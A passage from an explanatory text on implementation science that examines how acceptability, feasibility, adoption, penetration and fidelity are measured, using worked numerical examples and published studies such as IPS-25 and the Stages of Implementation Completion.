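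Weiner and colleagues suggested that if two of the outcomes were highly correlated, one could be used in place of the other, and Fehlberg and colleagues built on this when they proposed using acceptability alone. But a high correlation is not enough to justify this, because it shows only that people who give higher ratings on one scale tend to do so on the other. If every nurse on a ward rated a checklist exactly one point lower for feasibility than for acceptability, the correlation would be perfect, but a manager who saw only the acceptability scores would not know that the nurses had doubts about carrying it out.

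### Scores near the top, and surveys left unfinished

Many respondents give the highest possible answers, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A common rule of thumb is to suspect one when at least 15% of people get the maximum score. Among the Brazilian patients, 66% got the maximum for acceptability, 63% for appropriateness and 64% for feasibility. In *Implementation of singing groups for postnatal depression*, a study from a randomised trial, the median score was 5 out of 5 on all three scales at both 20 and 36 weeks. At least half of the participants could not have recorded any further improvement on each scale.

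The same pattern can appear before staff have used an intervention. O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall (2026), in *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, examined a survey at a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The unit planned to introduce a metronome to help staff give breaths at the recommended rate during resuscitation. The median score was 4 on every scale, and between 24% and 34% of respondents chose "completely agree" for each of the 12 statements.

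High scores may simply mean that people like the intervention. In the Philadelphia project, other evidence suggested that staff generally favoured the metronome, but they raised specific concerns about its design that the scores did not reflect. O'Halloran and colleagues point out that staff had only a description of it, so some may have been endorsing the general idea. They suggest adding more response options or reserving the top answer for people who have no reservations.

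The scales don't always produce high scores. Average ratings in the genomic testing study were only a little above neutral. Tan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *From research to practice*, asked patients and nurses at a Singapore hospital about a four-question form on patients' confidence in avoiding and coping with falls. Patients rated its acceptability at about 4.4 on average. Nurses, who administered the form and often had to reword or translate its questions, rated it at about 3.2. The scales can evidently detect reservations when an intervention creates work for the people answering.

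O'Halloran and colleagues also found that some people would not answer the statements. About a fifth of the clinicians' surveys were incomplete, and in all but one of those the respondent had stopped at the 12 statements. The statements came near the start of a short survey, after three questions and a brief description of the plan. Clinicians on the unit may have been tired of the statements after seeing them in several earlier surveys, or they may have found 12 similar statements tedious. Because the survey was anonymous, some of them may also have come back later and finished it. If the people who gave up were less enthusiastic than the rest, the published scores are too high, but there is no way to tell from the data whether they were.

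### One score, several labels

Weiner and colleagues provided no cut-off scores, and no norms against which a clinic could compare its result. Researchers who want to call an intervention "acceptable" have therefore set their own rules. O'Halloran and colleagues counted anything above 3 as favourable. In a Nigerian study, *Intravenous iron for anaemia in pregnancy*, Akinajo, Banke-Thomas and colleagues (2026) divided the total score into low, moderate and high, and described these levels as ad hoc. Tan and colleagues used the same three labels with different boundaries, which they described as "established". The trial protocol *Multicomponent Intervention to Improve Acute Myocardial Infarction Care in Tanzania* notes that the AIM has no validated cut-off and adopts a mean of 4, following earlier studies.

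Suppose that the staff of a ward average 3.75 for acceptability, the same as the invented nurse, which is a total of 15.

| Study | Rule | Label for a mean of 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Akinajo and colleagues | Total of 15 to 20 is high | High |
| O’Halloran and colleagues | Mean above 3 is favourable | Favourable |
| Tan and colleagues | Total of 12 to 15 is moderate | Moderate |
| *Multicomponent Intervention to Improve Acute Myocardial Infarction Care in Tanzania* | Mean of 4 or more is acceptable | Not acceptable |

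The choice of rule matters most in the Tanzanian trial, where mean acceptability is the primary outcome. The labels can also mislead. Under the Nigerian rule, totals from 10 to 14 are moderate, so a nurse who disagreed with two statements and was neutral about the other two would be classed as reporting "moderate" acceptability.

Some studies also change the scale. *Implementation and effectiveness outcomes of Community Health Advocacy Teams*, a study of mosquito net use in Ghana, used answers from 0 (never) to 4 (always). A score of 3 is one step below the top on that scale but neutral on the original. Readers can interpret such results only if researchers report the response options and the actual scores, preferably with the share of people who gave each answer.

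The most useful cut-off would be a score above which staff usually go on to use an intervention. Finding one requires evidence that the scores predict use.

### Do the scores predict use?

Weiner and colleagues left this question for a later study, and two other teams have since tested it with different interventions. Their results conflict.

Austin, Finney Rutten and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Care Team Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems*, studied cancer care staff at the Mayo Clinic and its community hospitals in the American Midwest. The hospitals were adding tools to their electronic records to help staff manage patients' symptoms. Staff filled in the three scales before the tools were introduced. Three months after the introduction, they reported how often they reviewed patients' symptom scores, opened alerts about severe symptoms, and referred patients to a specialist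 nurse or discussed patients with one. The analysis covered 94 people.

Staff who had rated the tools more acceptable were more likely to report each of the three behaviours at least occasionally. Each additional point on the acceptability scale roughly doubled the odds, so someone with an even chance of opening the alerts would instead have about a two in three chance. The estimates are imprecise, and for reviewing symptom scores the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to more than fourfold. Appropriateness also predicted all three behaviours once Austin and colleagues had adjusted for professional role, but feasibility predicted none of them.

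The main weakness is that the same people supplied both the ratings and the reports of use. Staff who like a system may be more likely to say they use it, and may remember using it more often than they did. Computer logs of who opened the alerts would have been better evidence.

Diaz, Milner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Provider Characteristics and Perceptions Influence the Adoption and Implementation*, followed 124 providers at community mental health centres in California who had trained to deliver a treatment for sleep problems. Research staff counted how many patients each provider referred, and providers logged their sessions every week, so the study relied less on staff's general impressions of their own behaviour. Ratings on the three scales straight after training did not predict referrals, the average number of sessions per patient or the number of patients who completed treatment.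 Even combined with providers' stated willingness and confidence, the scales explained only 3% to 4% of the differences among providers.

This is a more direct test of whether ratings predict what people do, but it had little chance of finding a relationship. Average ratings were between 4.56 and 4.66, so there was hardly any variation to relate to behaviour. The analysis also included only providers who had treated at least one patient, which left out those who took the training and never used it. Their ratings would matter most to a clinic trying to predict adoption. The study therefore provides some evidence that the scores don't predict how much use enthusiastic providers will make of the method, but almost none about whether they predict who will start using it.

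For now, the best-supported claim is that staff who find a tool acceptable are more likely to say later that they use it. Weiner and colleagues planned to survey a large group of providers who were still deciding whether to adopt a practice, and then see which of them did. That study would be a stronger test, especially if it included records of actual use.

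## Adoption and penetration

The three questionnaires record what people think of an intervention. Adoption and penetration are closer to what people do with it.

### Three events under one word

The 2011 taxonomy defines adoption as the "intention, initial decision, or action to try or employ" an intervention. An earlier version of the taxonomy called this outcome "uptake", according to *Outcomes for implementation science*, a review of instruments. The definition covers three events. Suppose a clinic director intends in January to offer a new therapy and signs a contract with its developers in April, and the first client receives it in October. In June, the clinic has adopted the therapy if adoption means intending or deciding to use it, but not if it means trying it.

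Even if the contract never leads to any use of the method, the clinic still counts as an adopter under the first two meanings. *The relative value of Pre-Implementation stages for successful implementation of evidence-informed programs* (Alley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,287 attempts by clinics, agencies and other sites to introduce one of 27 programmes, mostly in behavioural health and child welfare. Only 455 of the sites (35%) ever served a client. Of the 832 that gave up, 518 stopped in the first stage, when a site is still finding out about the programme, so they had hardly adopted it in any sense. But 131 stopped during detailed planning, and another 34 stopped in the later phase when sites hire and train staff. A study that counted decisions to adopt might well include many of these 165 sites, although none delivered the programme to anyone.

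Damschroder and colleagues avoid this problem in the CFIR outcomes addendum by calling the likelihood of a decision to use the intervention "adoptability", the decision itself "adoption", and actual delivery "implementation". In these terms, a clinic that signs up but never starts has adopted the therapy but not implemented it. Researchers who keep the 2011 definition can largely avoid the problem too by stating which of the three they measured.

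Researchers also need to state who adopted the method. Moullin, Ehrhart and Aarons (2018), in *Development and testing of the Measure of Innovation-Specific Implementation Intentions (MISII)*, describe the usual sequence, in which managers or policymakers decide to adopt an intervention and then each clinician has to adopt it too and change how she works. The sequence can also start with the staff. Imagine that four of a clinic's ten therapists use a free sleep-diary app with their clients, although the clinic has never approved it. Adoption is 40% among therapists and zero at the level of the organisation, and a researcher who surveyed only clinic directors would miss the app.

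The therapists' use of the app may not be an implementation outcome, since the clinic made no deliberate effort to introduce it. The clinic would still want to know about it, because nobody has trained these therapists or checked how they use the app.

### Two formulas for penetration

The 2011 taxonomy defines penetration as the integration of a practice within a service setting and its subsystems. Integration is hard to count, so in practice researchers use one of two ratios:

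recipient penetration = eligible people who receive the intervention ÷ all eligible people

provider penetration = providers who deliver the intervention ÷ providers trained or expected to deliver it

Provider penetration and recipient penetration can differ widely. If each therapist in a clinic delivers a new therapy to only one client, provider penetration is 100%, but most eligible clients may still go without it. Damschroder and colleagues count provider penetration as an implementation outcome but group recipient penetration with the intervention's impact on the people it is for.

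Neither ratio is the same as adoption by sites. Suppose 100 sites each have 200 eligible clients and ten providers. Sixty sites adopt a therapy, and half the eligible clients at those sites receive it. Each adopting site trains five providers, and 240 of these 300 providers then deliver the therapy.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by site | 60 ÷ 100 sites | 60% |
| Recipient penetration, all sites | 6,000 ÷ 20,000 eligible clients | 30% |
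| Recipient penetration, adopting sites only | 6,000 ÷ 12,000 eligible clients | 50% |
| Provider penetration, trained providers | 240 ÷ 300 providers | 80% |
| Provider penetration, all providers at adopting sites | 240 ÷ 600 providers | 40% |
| Provider penetration, all providers at all sites | 240 ÷ 1,000 providers | 24% |

All six figures describe the same rollout. The 80% is useful to whoever ran the training, because it shows that most trainees used what they learned. A health ministry that wants to know what share of clients the therapy has reached needs the 30%.

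### How the denominator changes the answer

Penetration among trained providers can fall even as more providers deliver the therapy. If the adopting sites train their other 300 providers, and 120 of these deliver the therapy, the number delivering it rises from 240 to 360, but penetration falls from 80% to 60% because the number trained has doubled. This ratio is also undefined for the sleep-diary app, because the clinic neither trained anyone to use it nor expected anyone to.

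The recipient figure depends on how large the adopting sites are:

recipient penetration = share of all eligible people who are at adopting sites × share of those people who receive the intervention

If 60 of 100 clinics adopt a method and deliver it to half of their eligible clients, adoption by site is 60%. Penetration, the share of all eligible clients who receive the method, also depends on the size of the adopting clinics. It is 30% (0.60 × 0.50) if all clinics have the same number of eligible clients, 20% if the adopters are mostly small clinics with 40% of the eligible clients, and 40% if they are large clinics with 80%.

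Reilly and colleagues propose a similar product, which multiplies reach (the share of the intended audience who take part) by adoption and by the extent to which organisations keep the intervention going. This works only if reach describes people at the adopting sites, but "intended audience" could also mean people at all sites. In the example, 50% reach × 60% adoption gives the correct 30%, before any allowance for sites that later stop. Reach measured across all 100 sites would already be 30%, and multiplying it by adoption would give 18%, which counts the non-adopting sites against the therapy twice.

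Penetration also depends on who is counted as eligible. A clinic that treats 40 of its 50 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression has a penetration of 80%. If another 50 patients have undiagnosed depression, the true figure is 40%. Better screening would lower the reported penetration, even if the clinic treated as many patients as before.

The same choice affects published success rates. Wong, Schaper and Saldana (2022), in *Rates of sustainment in the Universal Stages of Implementation Completion*, counted 183 sites whose programme had certified them as competent to deliver it. These were 58.5% of the sites that had served at least one client and whose result was known, but only 15.6% of the total when the 861 sites that had given up before serving anyone were included. The first figure is relevant to a site that has already started, and the second to an agency still deciding whether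 to try.

The adoption rate also depends on whether it is calculated across all sites or averaged across programmes. In the study by Alley and colleagues, 35% of sites started, but the average programme had a start rate of 62%, because some programmes with many sites had low rates. If one programme starts at 10 of 100 sites and another at 9 of 10, the rate is 17% across sites and 50% across programmes. A funder who saw only the 50% figure would greatly overestimate how many sites started.

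### Adoption in RE-AIM

*Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework* (Holtrop, Estabrooks and colleagues, 2021) defines adoption as the number, proportion and representativeness of the settings, and of the staff within them, who are willing to start a programme, together with their reasons. *Fidelity to and comparative results across behavioral interventions*, a systematic review, calculates the adoption rate by dividing the number who agreed to deliver an intervention by the number invited. Because both measure willingness rather than use, a clinic that signs up but never starts can count as an adopter here too. RE-AIM adds representativeness, which is whether the settings and staff who take part resemble those who don't. If the 60 adopting sites in the example were all well-staffed city clinics, the 60% rate would be correct, but rural clients would have no access to the therapy, and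 the rate would be a poor guide to whether the other 40 sites could deliver it. Researchers seldom report representativeness. *A systematic review of reach, adoption, implementation and maintenance of Internet-based interventions*, which covers programmes to prevent eating disorders, found it reported for settings in only 2% of the 49 studies assessed on this point. According to *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, researchers also often confuse adoption, which describes settings and staff, with reach, which describes the people a programme is for.

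### Administrative records and usage logs

Bills, insurance claims and referral records are a convenient source for both ratios because organisations already keep them for other purposes. However, they can lack detail. For example, a claim may show that a client had an hour of therapy but not which therapy it was.

Software can record use more directly. *Implementing an mHealth system for substance use disorders in primary care* describes a clinic whose patients used Seva, a mobile system that produced an online report for clinicians. After 11 months, 5 of the clinic's 17 clinicians had never opened the report. Nine had logged in on an average of fewer than four days, and the other three on an average of about 72. Provider penetration was therefore 71% if opening the report once counts as use, and 18% if only extensive use counts.

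Both figures use all 17 clinicians as the denominator, which may understate how well the clinic did. Staff had worried that logging in would be inconvenient, so a few agreed to check the report once or twice a week and pass on anything important, such as a relapse. If only those few were expected to use it, penetration could have been close to 100%. However, two of the frequent users were on the research team, so their use is weak evidence of what ordinary staff would do.

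The login counts also missed some use. Late in the year, two clinicians set up email alerts about relapses and could act on these without opening the report. The counts would also leave out colleagues who acted on information passed to them. A login shows only that someone opened the report, not that they read it or did anything for the patient.

### The Stages of Implementation Completion

The Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC) dates each step an organisation takes, from first contact onwards, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which step counts as adoption. Chamberlain, Brown and Saldana (2011) introduced the SIC in *Observational measure of implementation progress in community based settings*, during a trial in 51 counties in California and Ohio. The counties were considering a programme that places children with mental health and behavioural problems in specially supported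 foster homes instead of group homes.

| Stage | Example of a dated step |
|---|---|
| 1. Engagement | The site indicates interest |
| 2. Consideration of feasibility | The site completes a feasibility questionnaire |
| 3. Readiness planning | The site completes a written implementation plan |
| 4. Staff hired and trained | The agency hires its first staff member |
| 5. Adherence monitoring in place | Staff receive training in the data system |
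| 6. Services and consultation begin | The first child enters a foster home |
| 7. Ongoing services and monitoring | The programme reviews the site's work |
| 8. Competency | The site receives certification |

The three meanings of adoption fall at different points in this table. Interest in stage 1 resembles an intention, and the first placement in stage 6 is clearly an action. The decision is harder to locate because agreeing to consider the programme, also in stage 1, falls short of a decision, and a finished plan in stage 3 probably comes some time after one.

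An outside evaluator can enter the dates of routine set-up activities without asking site staff to fill in anything. The Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC) then gives three scores: the furthest stage a site has entered, the time it spent in each stage, and the share of each stage's activities it completed.

Chamberlain and colleagues report results for three counties. The first spent almost two years on the first three stages, but then placed a child about 60 days later and finished all eight stages in 1,211 days. The second got through the first three stages in just over eight months but took 1,788 days in total. The third gave up in stage 3 after 165 days. The percentages in the paper's table imply that it had completed 7 of the 13 activities by then, although the text says it skipped 7. A yes-or-no measure of adoption taken after one year would have shown no child placed in any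 of the three counties, but not that two were still working through the stages.

Alley and colleagues tested whether SIC scores predict which sites start serving clients, using the Universal SIC, a version made up of 46 activities common to many programmes. Their model predicted that a site completing 75% of the activities in the first three stages had a 95% chance of serving a client, compared with 2% for a site completing 25%. Of the sites that completed these three stages, 93% served a client. The scores were fairly reliable, with a statistic equivalent to Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for the first three stages and 0.93 for the next four. Site-level reliability was lower, at 0.72 and 0.69.

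The contrast between 95% and 2% overstates how well the SIC can forecast. Of the 832 sites that never started, 798 gave up during the first three stages, and sites complete no further activities after giving up. A low score therefore partly reflects that a site has already stopped. A better test would score all sites on a fixed date while they were still active, then see which ones started. It would also help if other researchers ran the test, since Saldana helped create the instrument and is an author of the validation study.

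The results for the first stage are more informative, because a site can complete everything in it and still be far from starting. Averaged across programmes, a site that completed this stage had a predicted 79% chance of starting. But the chance was below 40% for more than a fifth of the programmes, which accounted for nearly half of all sites. For those programmes, the number of sites that had shown interest would be a very poor estimate of how many would ever start delivery.

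The SIC may also take a long time to complete, and its developers recommend hiring their team to adapt it and analyse the data, according to *Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment*, a review of measures. The universal version allows comparison across programmes, but Saldana, Schaper and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Standardized Measurement of Implementation* that it is less sensitive than versions written for a single programme.

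### Self-reported and recorded use

Asking people is usually the cheapest way to measure use, and often the only way when no log exists. The reliability of their answers depends on what they have to remember and how researchers handle gaps in the answers. *Agreement between self-reports and statutory health insurance claims data on healthcare utilization* compared the two sources for 274 patients with mental disorders. The sources agreed on whether a patient had stayed in hospital during a six-month period in 81% of cases. They agreed on whether a patient had received outpatient care in only 64% of cases, with 176 patients reporting such care and insurance records showing it for 261.

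Most of that gap may come from missing answers rather than poor memory. Of the 98 patients who did not report outpatient care, 97 had no answer on record, and the comparison evidently counted a missing answer as no use. Some of these patients had probably skipped the question. A researcher who counted missing answers the same way when calculating recipient penetration would get a figure that was too low.

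Providers tend to over-report their use of a method. In *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024) studied 36 clinicians in and around Philadelphia who treated young people. The clinicians recorded 100 sessions and reported, ideally within 48 hours, which of 12 cognitive behavioural therapy techniques they had used in each. Trained raters scored the same techniques from the recordings, using the same scale. The clinicians reported a median of seven techniques per session, while the raters identified a median of three.

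These were good conditions for accurate reporting, since the clinicians had received half an hour of training on the form and a manual with examples. A clinician and a rater may still disagree about whether a passing remark counts as a technique, so some of the difference may reflect different definitions. The count also doesn't measure how well the clinicians used each technique, which is a matter of fidelity. Schriger and colleagues cite some evidence from other research that clinicians can report reliably on their own practice, but considerably more that they overstate it. In the larger trial that supplied the data, scores from simulated role plays did not differ significantly from those based on recordings, so role play may be a substitute where recording is impractical.

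Schriger and colleagues found that more experienced clinicians overstated their use of the techniques by a larger amount, so self-reports may not show who uses them most. With each additional year of experience, clinicians reported 0.12 more techniques per session, while raters heard 0.05 fewer. Over ten years, that is about one more technique reported and half a technique fewer observed. The sample was small and the analysis did not adjust for multiple comparisons, but the two trends differed clearly on all three scores. An agency that relied on self-reports would offer extra training to its newer clinicians, although the recordings suggest that more experienced clinicians used the techniques less.

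## Fidelity

Records of use can show that a therapist delivered a method, but usually not whether she delivered it properly. The 2011 taxonomy defines fidelity as the degree to which providers deliver an intervention as its original protocol prescribes or as its developers intended. Psychotherapy researchers often call this treatment integrity. In *Implementation Matters*, a 2008 review of prevention programmes for young people, Durlak and DuPre call it "implementation" and use "fidelity" only for following the protocol.

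### Five dimensions

Researchers commonly divide fidelity into five dimensions, and a provider can do well on some and badly on others. The table gives scores for an imaginary town that runs the Strengthening Families Program, an American course of seven weekly sessions for parents and their sixth-grade children. The course aims to prevent young people from using alcohol and drugs. *The Role of Program Implementation Quality in Family-Focused Substance-Use Prevention for Youth* (Hur, Chilenski and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the course in which observers ticked off the prescribed items that leaders covered and rated the leaders' manner and the families' participation from 0 to 4.

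| Dimension | What it covers | The imaginary town |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether leaders deliver the prescribed content | High: leaders cover 95% of the items |
| Exposure, or dose | How much of the course families get | Low: the average family attends three of the seven sessions |
| Quality of delivery | How well leaders deliver the content | High: 3.6 out of 4 |
| Participant responsiveness | How far families take part and show interest | Low: 1.2 out of 4 |
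| Differentiation | How distinct the course is from other programmes | Low: leaders add half an hour of the school's existing drug lessons to each session |

An evaluator who checked only the content would report 95% fidelity. But the average family came to only three of the seven sessions, so if every session has the same number of items, that family received about 41% of the content (0.95 × 3/7). Exposure is ambiguous here, because it could mean the seven sessions the leaders held or the three the average family attended. Exposure also differs from penetration. Only 17% of eligible families enrolled in the real trial, but those families could still have received the whole course.

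A checklist of prescribed content would miss the extra drug lessons. Some adherence scales list only the methods therapists should use, while others also list methods they should avoid (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022, *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*). Only the second kind can detect unwanted additions.

Participant responsiveness is the hardest dimension to interpret, because bored teenagers may be reacting to a dull course that the leaders delivered exactly as written. An average of all five scores would hide both this problem and the poor attendance. *Improving fidelity of implementation of self-administered pulse oximetry and remote patient monitoring*, a study of home oxygen monitoring in Honduras, reports each component separately, on the grounds that there is no validated way to combine them and that separate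 scores are more useful to people trying to improve delivery.

### Essential components

The leaders in the imaginary town left out 5% of the content. This might be harmless if they skipped a greeting, but serious if they skipped the practice in resisting pressure from friends. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a list, made in advance, of the components the course depends on. Without one, the observer must either treat every departure as a fault, including sensible ones, or decide after seeing the results which departures mattered. Deciding afterwards would let a developer blame any disappointing result on delivery, since hardly any provider follows a protocol perfectly.

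Researchers encountered a version of this problem with Individual Placement and Support (IPS), which helps people with severe mental illness find ordinary paid jobs. Early descriptions of IPS gave little attention to advising clients on how a wage would affect their benefits, and the first fidelity scale, published in 1997, left this out. According to *Validation of the Revised Individual Placement and Support Fidelity Scale (IPS-25)* (2012), the first scale also did not measure how staff approached employers, although this had always been a key part of the method. A site could therefore get the top score while neglecting both.

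Developers can also be wrong about which components are essential. The best test is an experiment that removes or changes one component. Comparing sites is cheaper, but it can't show the importance of a component that nearly every site delivers in full, because too few sites lack it.

Providers sometimes change a method deliberately to suit their setting, which researchers call adaptation. All three studies of adaptation in Durlak and DuPre's review found that it was associated with better results, so departing from the protocol isn't always harmful. *Predictive Association of Low- and High-Fidelity Supported Employment Programs with Multiple Outcomes* explains that researchers in Japan rewrote items on the IPS scale, including those on working with mental health treatment teams, because the country has no community mental health centres. A high score on the Japanese scale therefore shows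 fidelity to a revised method. Evidence for the original method applies to the revised one only as far as the changes left the essential components intact.

### Ways to measure it

| Method | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own report | Low: a short form after each session | Providers tend to overstate what they did |
| Observer with a checklist | High: an observer's time for every session checked | Providers may take more care while someone is watching |
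| Rated recordings | High: trained raters, and more than one for a check on agreement | Patients who refuse recording are missing, and raters usually hear only some sessions |
| Automatic logs | Low once the software exists | Logs count sessions or screens opened, but miss quality and anything done outside the software |

Errors in self-reports can hide a real relationship between delivery and results. Durlak and DuPre's review includes two studies that analysed self-reports and observations separately. Observers' scores were related to all three outcomes in one study and to two of three in the other. Providers' self-reports were related to none in either study.

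Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, compared three sources of adherence ratings at two clinics in Stockholm. Patients rated their therapists' adherence as high, therapists rated their own as moderate to high, and trained observers rated it as moderate. The difference may not be due entirely to generous ratings by patients and therapists, because they judged the whole treatment while the observers heard only the fifth session.

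Recording also affected who took part in the Stockholm study. Of 130 patients invited, 38 declined, and 18 of these were uncomfortable being recorded. Four of the 18 mentioned social anxiety, one of the conditions the clinics were treating. The recordings may therefore underrepresent some patients with whom therapists find it hardest to follow a protocol.

Ideally, according to Power and colleagues, more than one rater would regularly rate recorded sessions, sampled at random from each phase of treatment. Few clinics have the resources for this. Even counting sessions can be too much work. Ruud, Šaltytė Benth and colleagues (2025) studied Norwegian services for people with psychosis in *A secondary exploratory study of associations between patient- and clinician-reported clinical outcomes*. Clinicians took so long to extract the counts from patient records that the researchers later asked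 them to estimate exposure on a five-point scale instead. An automatic log would be well suited to counting sessions.

### The Supported Employment Fidelity Scale

The revised IPS scale, also called the Supported Employment Fidelity Scale or IPS-25, is among the best-tested fidelity scales. Assessors score each of its 25 items from 1 to 5. The table summarises five items, drawing mostly on the Centre for Mental Health's *UK IPS Fidelity Scale* (2023). Employment specialists are the staff who help clients find and keep work.

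| Item | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload size | 41 or more clients per specialist | 20 or fewer |
| Zero exclusion | A formal policy excludes clients who seem unready for work | Every client who wants to work can use the service, and many sources refer clients |
| Work incentives planning | Most clients can't easily get advice on benefits | A specially trained planner advises clients before they start a job, and they get further help when their hours or pay change |
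| Disclosure | None of four good practices for helping clients decide what to tell employers about a disability | All four |
| Rapid job search | First contact with an employer comes up to a year after the client joins | First contact comes within a month, on average |

The manual recommends that two trained assessors spend a day and a half at each site. They interview staff and clients, observe team meetings and contacts with employers, and read client records. The assessors score the site separately, then settle any differences.

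Total scores run from 25 to 125. A programme that scores 73 or less does not count as IPS. Scores from 74 to 99 indicate fair fidelity, 100 to 114 good fidelity, and 115 or more exemplary fidelity. *From promise to practice* reports 38 reviews in New Zealand between June 2020 and June 2026, with scores from 52 to 114. Only 14 of the reviews showed good fidelity.

Every item has equal weight in the total, so high scores on some items can hide a serious failure on another. A programme that scored 5 on 24 items and 1 on zero exclusion would total 121, which is rated exemplary, even though it had a formal policy of turning away clients it thought unready for work. Anyone who regards open access as essential to IPS should check that item as well as the total.

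The scores modestly predict employment. *Validation of the Revised Individual Placement and Support Fidelity Scale (IPS-25)* compared scores with employment at 79 sites in eight American states. On average, 29% of clients had worked during the quarter at sites whose scores did not qualify as IPS, 32% at sites with fair fidelity, 39% at those with good fidelity and 44% at those with exemplary fidelity. The correlation between score and employment rate was 0.34, so fidelity accounted for about 12% of the variation in employment rates among sites. When Kim, Bond and colleagues (2015) repeated the analysis with 79 programmes in 12 states, the correlation was 0.27.

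These figures may understate the relationship, because nearly all the sites in the first study were trying to deliver IPS faithfully and two-thirds scored 100 or more. The older 15-item scale's correlation with employment averaged 0.39 across six studies. The highest correlation, 0.76, came from a study that included sites using quite different methods. *Predictive validity of evidence-based practices in supported employment* (Lockett, Waghorn and colleagues, 2016) concludes from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that good fidelity may be necessary for good employment results but is not sufficient.

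### Does better delivery go with better results?

Durlak and DuPre reviewed evidence on 542 interventions and concluded that better delivery is associated with better results. Five meta-analyses covered 483 of these. In one, mentoring programmes that monitored their delivery had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. In another, monitored anti-bullying programmes had twice the average effect of the others. However, monitoring delivery is not the same as delivering well, and organisations that can afford to monitor a programme may have other advantages.

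The largest difference in the review comes from 46 drug prevention programmes with an average effect of 0.02. Researchers estimated that the effect would have been 0.24 if staff had delivered the programmes consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other drug prevention. This is a statistical projection, and part of the increase comes from the assumption about the comparison groups rather than from better delivery.

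The remaining 59 studies measured delivery more directly, most often as adherence or dose. In 45 of them (76%), better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Durlak and DuPre suspect that delivery varied too little in 8 of the other 14 for a relationship to show. The count supports their conclusion but does not measure the strength of the relationship, and a study could count as supportive even if half of its outcomes were unrelated to delivery.

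Research on psychotherapy is less encouraging. Power and colleagues combined 62 studies of adult therapy in which trained raters had scored sessions. They separated adherence from competence, which is the skill with which a therapist uses the prescribed methods. The correlation between adherence and patients' results was 0.06 in most studies and 0.04 in those that allowed for differences between therapists. Neither was distinguishable from zero. The correlation for competence was 0.17 in most studies but 0.03 in the seven samples that allowed for these differences.

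In seven other samples, researchers combined adherence and competence in one score, and the correlations were higher, at 0.15 and 0.23. This might mean that following a protocol helps only when a therapist does it skilfully. But seven samples are few, and the studies differed in what the combined score included. For children and adolescents, a meta-analysis by Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, found a correlation of 0.096 for adherence, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in results.

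Part of the contrast with prevention programmes may arise because delivery varies more in those programmes than in therapy trials. Durlak and DuPre often found gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points between providers or sites in the same study. Therapists in trials are trained and supervised to keep them close to the protocol, which leaves less variation to relate to patients' results. If the relationship is linear and training halves the spread in adherence, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.16, even though adherence matters as much as before. The therapy studies therefore give little reason to think that a therapist could abandon the protocol without harm. They do suggest that, among trained therapists, closer adherence is a poor guide to which patients will improve.

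### Why the correlations do not prove cause

A site that delivers a method faithfully may also have experienced staff, good management and low turnover, any of which could help its clients. In the IPS study, sites that had taken part for longer had both higher fidelity and higher employment. Adjusting for length of participation and local unemployment reduced the correlation between fidelity and employment from 0.34 to 0.24, but the researchers had no measure of staff skill or management. They estimated that raising a site's fidelity score from below 74 to 100 or more might increase its employment rate by about 10 percentage points. That estimate assumes that fidelity causes the whole difference in employment between sites in those two score ranges.

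Results can also affect fidelity scores. Several IPS items concern support for clients who already have jobs, so a site where few clients work has less opportunity to show that it does this well. A therapist can work through the protocol when a patient is improving but may have to set it aside in a crisis. Adherence would then correlate with better results even if it had no effect. If therapists instead follow the protocol more rigidly when treatment is going badly, that could hide a real benefit.

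A stronger test would randomly assign some sites to receive help with fidelity and then compare their patients with those at other sites. Ruud and colleagues used data from a trial close to this design. Each of 39 Norwegian clinical units chose two of four practices for treating psychosis. The researchers randomly selected one of the two to support with training, site visits and feedback, and provided only a written manual for the other. This support raised fidelity for three of the four practices, but Ruud and colleagues found no positive association between fidelity and outcomes among 325 patients.

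This is only weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter. Many patients dropped out, and clinicians offered two of the practices to only a limited selection of patients, so a unit's score could be high even if most of its patients in the study had received little of the practice. The analysis also related fidelity scores to results across all the units instead of comparing the randomised groups, so even a positive association would not have proved that higher fidelity improved results.

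### A good method badly used, or a fragile method?

Some methods may work only when providers deliver them almost perfectly. Consider two invented treatments, with benefit measured in points on a symptom scale.

| Share of essential components delivered | Benefit of treatment A | Benefit of treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 |
| 60% | 1 | 6 |

Treatment A would do better than B in a closely supervised trial, but B would do more good in a clinic that delivered 80% or 60% of the components. Durlak and DuPre found that programmes often had good results with delivery at around 60%, that few studies reported delivery above 80%, and that none recorded perfect delivery by every provider. A treatment that needs perfect delivery is therefore unlikely to get it. The studies calculated these percentages differently, so 60% is not a general threshold for success.

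If a clinic delivers 60% of treatment A and its patients barely improve, this is an implementation failure by the 2011 definition, because staff did not use the treatment properly. But effectiveness is how much good an intervention does in ordinary conditions, which include imperfect delivery. If most clinics deliver about 60%, A is also less effective than B, and its design may still be at fault.

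Low fidelity may be the fault of the clinics or of the treatment, depending on how much fidelity the clinics could achieve with support they can afford. If two extra days of training would raise fidelity from 60% to nearly 100%, the treatment is good but clinics are using it badly. If well-supported clinics remain at 60%, the treatment is fragile, and its developers should simplify it or make it more tolerant of mistakes. Evaluators therefore need to know both how benefit changes with fidelity and how much support can raise fidelity.

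The Norwegian trial shows that the effect of implementation support on fidelity can differ greatly between methods. Two of its practices were a programme that taught patients to manage their illness and one that gave families education and support. Both were new to nearly all the units that chose them, and both came with training, site visits and telephone supervision. This implementation support raised fidelity by 2.24 standard deviations more than a manual alone for the illness management programme, but by only 0.27 for the family programme.

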